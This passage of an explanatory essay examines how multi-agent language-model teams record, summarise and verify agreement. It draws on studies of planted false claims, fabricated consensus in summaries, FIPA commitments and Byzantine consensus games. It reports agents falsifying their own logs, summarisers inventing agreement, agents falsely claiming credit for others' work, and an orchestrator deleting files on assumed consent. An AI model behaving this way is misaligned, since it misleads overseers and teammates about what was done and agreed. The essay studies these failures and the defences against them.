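Knowing the origin may not explain the whole improvement. Giving the claim its own field could have encouraged agents to copy it instead of rewriting it, and Cao and Dou did not test the parts of their framework separately. The models were also small, with four to eight billion parameters.

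Some models were poor at copying the origin. In the mixed chain, the fourth model returned all the details correctly in only 65% of cases. Having software carry the origin alongside the message would be safer than asking agents to reproduce it. Even then, the receiver learns only that a claim has no support, and still has to decide what to do about it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built software that makes part of that decision. It sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims, and compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns claims that contradict them to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. The designer chooses how it handles the remaining, uncertain claims. On the fastest setting, it forwards them with a warning, and on the strictest it tries to verify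 every one.

The researchers planted false claims in three multi-agent systems and tested software that identified such claims and blocked them. The final result was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs on the software's fastest setting and 94% on its strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. Successful runs used 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens as they did with self-review. When the software identified false claims without blocking them, only 3.1% of runs ended clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. A rival method that judged whole messages kept 79% of runs clean, but it blocked so much that only 11% produced a usable result.

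These planted claims were about the task, not about another agent's position. No knowledge base contains B's answer to a proposal, so the software would have to look it up in B's row of the table. It could then block D's claim that "B accepts" before other agents repeated it. This matters because a false claim is hard to correct once it has been repeated. But if the software confirmed a false claim, it would then block true claims that contradicted it.

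### Summaries that allow for disagreement

A final summary can invent an agreement even when every earlier message is accurate. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026), agents played a crisis committee with a fixed budget, and a model then summarised the outcome. Its instructions pushed it towards consensus and gave it no way to report a lack of consensus. A stronger model compared each sentence of the summary with the record of the debate. On average, it found support for 29% of the sentences after high-conflict debates and 18% after low-conflict ones.

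The software allowed up to three attempts at a summary, which raised the average to about 60%. It published a summary only if at least 95% of the sentences had support, and otherwise listed the unresolved claims. It withheld the summary after 75% of the high-conflict debates and 60% of the low-conflict ones, so a team using this rule would often get no summary.

The figures count unsupported sentences of every kind, not only false claims of agreement. Masłowski and Chudziak also had no human labels to check the judge against. The choice of judge made a large difference. When the same model wrote and checked the summaries, it approved 86% of the compromises it should have rejected. The stronger model still approved more than a third of those that could not be reconciled with the debate.

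A team should probably give its summariser a "no agreement" option before it pays for a second model. Readers may well prefer to be told about a deadlock. In a survey of 33 people, mostly students and graduates, average trust was 3.27 out of 5 for a report of a deadlock and 2.45 for an invented compromise, although two thirds of the participants found the ordinary summaries more fluent.

### One agreement, step by step

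Suppose the four agents in the billing example use a shared table. The orchestrator proposes to rewrite the invoice export code and then permanently delete the old invoice files. All four agents must accept the same version of this proposal before the new code goes live or anyone deletes a file. Until then, they may write drafts on their own branches, since anyone can throw a draft away.

| Time | Event | A | B | C | D |
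|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Orchestrator posts version 1 | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| 9:05 | A and D accept | Accepts 1 | No answer | No answer | Accepts 1 |
| 9:08 | B sets a condition | Accepts 1 | Accepts 1 if it adds refund tests | No answer | Accepts 1 |
| 9:10 | Orchestrator posts version 2, with refund tests | No answer on 2 | No answer on 2 | No answer on 2 | No answer on 2 |
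| 9:15 | B and D accept | No answer on 2 | Accepts 2 | No answer on 2 | Accepts 2 |
| 9:40 | A accepts, C sets a condition | Accepts 2 | Accepts 2 | Accepts 2 if the old files stay until Friday's tax report | Accepts 2 |

At 9:10, A and D had already accepted version 1, but their acceptances don't carry over to version 2, since A, for example, might think the extra tests will delay the release. The table keeps the earlier answers in its history, so at 9:15 an accurate report would be: "B and D accept version 2. A has accepted only version 1. C has not answered." A simple program could produce that report from the table, so nobody would have to trust a language model to summarise the answers.

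Version 2 seems to meet B's condition, but the orchestrator may have added tests only for full refunds when B also meant partial ones. Because asking B takes just one message, the software doesn't automatically count B as accepting version 2.

If the orchestrator had treated C's silence as consent and deleted the old files at 9:15, before C answered at 9:40, C could not have produced the tax report. The orchestrator now has to post version 3, which keeps the files until after Friday, and ask everyone again. This is a lot of procedure for a small plan. A could shorten it by accepting version 2 "and any later version that only postpones the deletion", but somebody would then have to judge whether version 3 qualifies.

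Before the deletion, the orchestrator should ask any agent that has not confirmed the current version to confirm it. If C has crashed, waiting for its confirmation could block the team indefinitely, so the team needs to name a person who can decide in C's absence. The team should also require confirmation only for steps that nobody can undo, because an agent that has to confirm every small change may start to approve changes without reading them.

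### What a message commits its sender to

Designers of agent languages were asking what makes a report correct long before language models existed. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, published a standard set of message types. FIPA (2002) defined one of them, "inform", by what the sender believes. Agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement *φ* only if

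*B*ᵢ*φ* ∧ ¬*B*ᵢ(*Bif*ⱼ*φ* ∨ *Uif*ⱼ*φ*).

In words, *i* must believe *φ* and must not already believe that *j* has a view on it, firm or uncertain. D's "Everyone agrees" breaks this standard if D disbelieved it, but not if D believed it after misreading the replies.

An auditor has no way to determine whether a program complies with a rule about its beliefs. According to *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), the computer scientists Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge both discussed this problem in 1998. Even a language model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of its beliefs.

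Singh proposed defining messages by the social commitments they create. As *G2CP* (2026) summarises the argument, a message's meaning should rest on publicly observable facts, not on private mental states. When D tells the orchestrator that B accepts version 2, D commits itself to that being true. If B's row shows otherwise, D has broken the commitment, whether it lied or misread. C's promise to write the refund tests is also a commitment, and it needs a cancellation rule, such as requiring C to tell B before giving up.

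Commitments make reports checkable, but they don't show whether a false report was a lie or a mistake. It is also unclear what consequences an agent would face for breaking a commitment, since it may stop running when the task ends. In practice, the organisation that deployed the agent would have to take responsibility for the breach.

The older standard, FIPA, offers a way to prevent one of D's mistakes. A message that accepts a proposal has a separate place for conditions. For example, an agent that is offered a meeting "anytime on Tuesday" can accept on condition that the meeting starts at 11:00. A program that copied the whole message could not lose B's refund tests by shortening a sentence.

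### Why certainty is out of reach

Even with a good record, agents that communicate by messages can't be completely certain that they agree. Computer scientists explain this with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" and won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. But the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and needs one in return.

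No number of confirmations solves the problem. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The sender of the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. The receiver must therefore attack even if it never arrives, because otherwise the sender might attack alone. But then the generals could drop the last message without changing anything, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needs the fewest messages. That leaves only a plan with no messages, and generals who have never communicated have no agreed time to attack.

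The generals lack common knowledge, which would require that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one more level.

A working team doesn't need guaranteed message delivery. If each message is sent three times and each copy has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of being lost, all three copies will be lost only one time in a million. The orchestrator also doesn't have to act at the same instant as the other agents. It needs confirmation that all four agents have accepted version 3, but they don't need confirmation that it received their replies. If a reply gets lost, the orchestrator asks again, which only causes a delay.

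A single shared table also helps because it puts all the answers in one order. The software can check the four rows and release the deletion in the same step. A withdrawal stops the deletion only if it reaches the table before that step. The agents should know about this cutoff in advance.

### The price of strict agreement

Exact agreement can be hard to reach even when every message arrives. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. In each round, the agents sent everyone a number with a justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop. The group succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. The researchers call this a Byzantine consensus game, after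 the computer science term for participants that may behave in any way, including sabotage.

In 600 runs without saboteurs, 41.6% of groups succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed groups ran out of their 50 rounds rather than agreeing on an invalid number. The larger of the two models succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention saboteurs, but in 59.1% when they included a warning that there might be some. Adding real saboteurs reduced success further, again mainly because groups ran out of rounds.

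The models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, are small, and stronger ones may do much better. The agents in Shao's puzzle groups usually reached the same answer, so stalling isn't a general trait of agents. But with no saboteurs, a few lines of code could have finished this game at once by choosing the lowest starting number. This suggests letting agents state their positions and leaving the counting to software.

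For someone who relies on reports, a stall is better than a false "Everyone agrees" because, although it delays the work, people can see that it has happened.

### Who keeps the record

The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified their own logs, so the record must be outside their control. Software should save messages and test results as they occur, and agents should only be able to read them. Each agent must be able to update its own position, but the table can keep every earlier entry.

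How easy this is depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. One organisation can keep the table on its own server. Several organisations would have to choose a record keeper they all trust, or each keep signed copies of the messages. On the open internet, nobody can require a stranger's agent to fill in a table, but an organisation can refuse to act until that agent confirms its position directly.

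### Rewarding accurate reports

Developers could also train agents to report accurately. Suppose a reporter earns 1 point for correctly reporting that B has accepted, loses *c* points for reporting an acceptance that never happened, and gets 0 points for answering "unclear, ask B". If the reporter puts the probability of acceptance at *p*, reporting acceptance earns it *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

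The penalty for a false report should reflect how much the report harms the team. If a false start wastes ten hours and asking B takes one, as before, the orchestrator should start only if it is at least 90% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 9 points. With a penalty of 1 point, an agent would learn to report acceptance whenever acceptance seemed more likely than not.

An agent's reward must not depend on whether its news is good. It should receive the same reward for correctly reporting a failed test as for correctly reporting a pass. Yadav and colleagues offered agents a bonus for sharing information, and their results suggest that incentives can change what agents pass on. But they offered the bonus in the instructions, so the results don't show what training would achieve or whether the effect would last.

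Rewarding agents for their individual contributions could make reports less accurate. Anderson argues that when several agents share a task and training rewards each for its apparent contribution, they have an incentive to claim credit falsely, or to disguise their work so that others can't take credit for it. For example, A might correct one line of C's tests and report that it had completed them. Anderson doubts that adding an LLM judge would solve the problem, because agents that gain from such behaviour would be under pressure to learn subtler versions of it. Although this argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, it gives developers a reason to assign credit using the record of changes and never agents' own reports.

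Rewarding only the team's result would stop agents from competing for credit, but it might make them too agreeable. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they came to defer to other agents. A team of such agents might accept whatever the orchestrator proposed. Its table of positions would then record their acceptances accurately, but those acceptances would be very weak evidence that the proposal was good.
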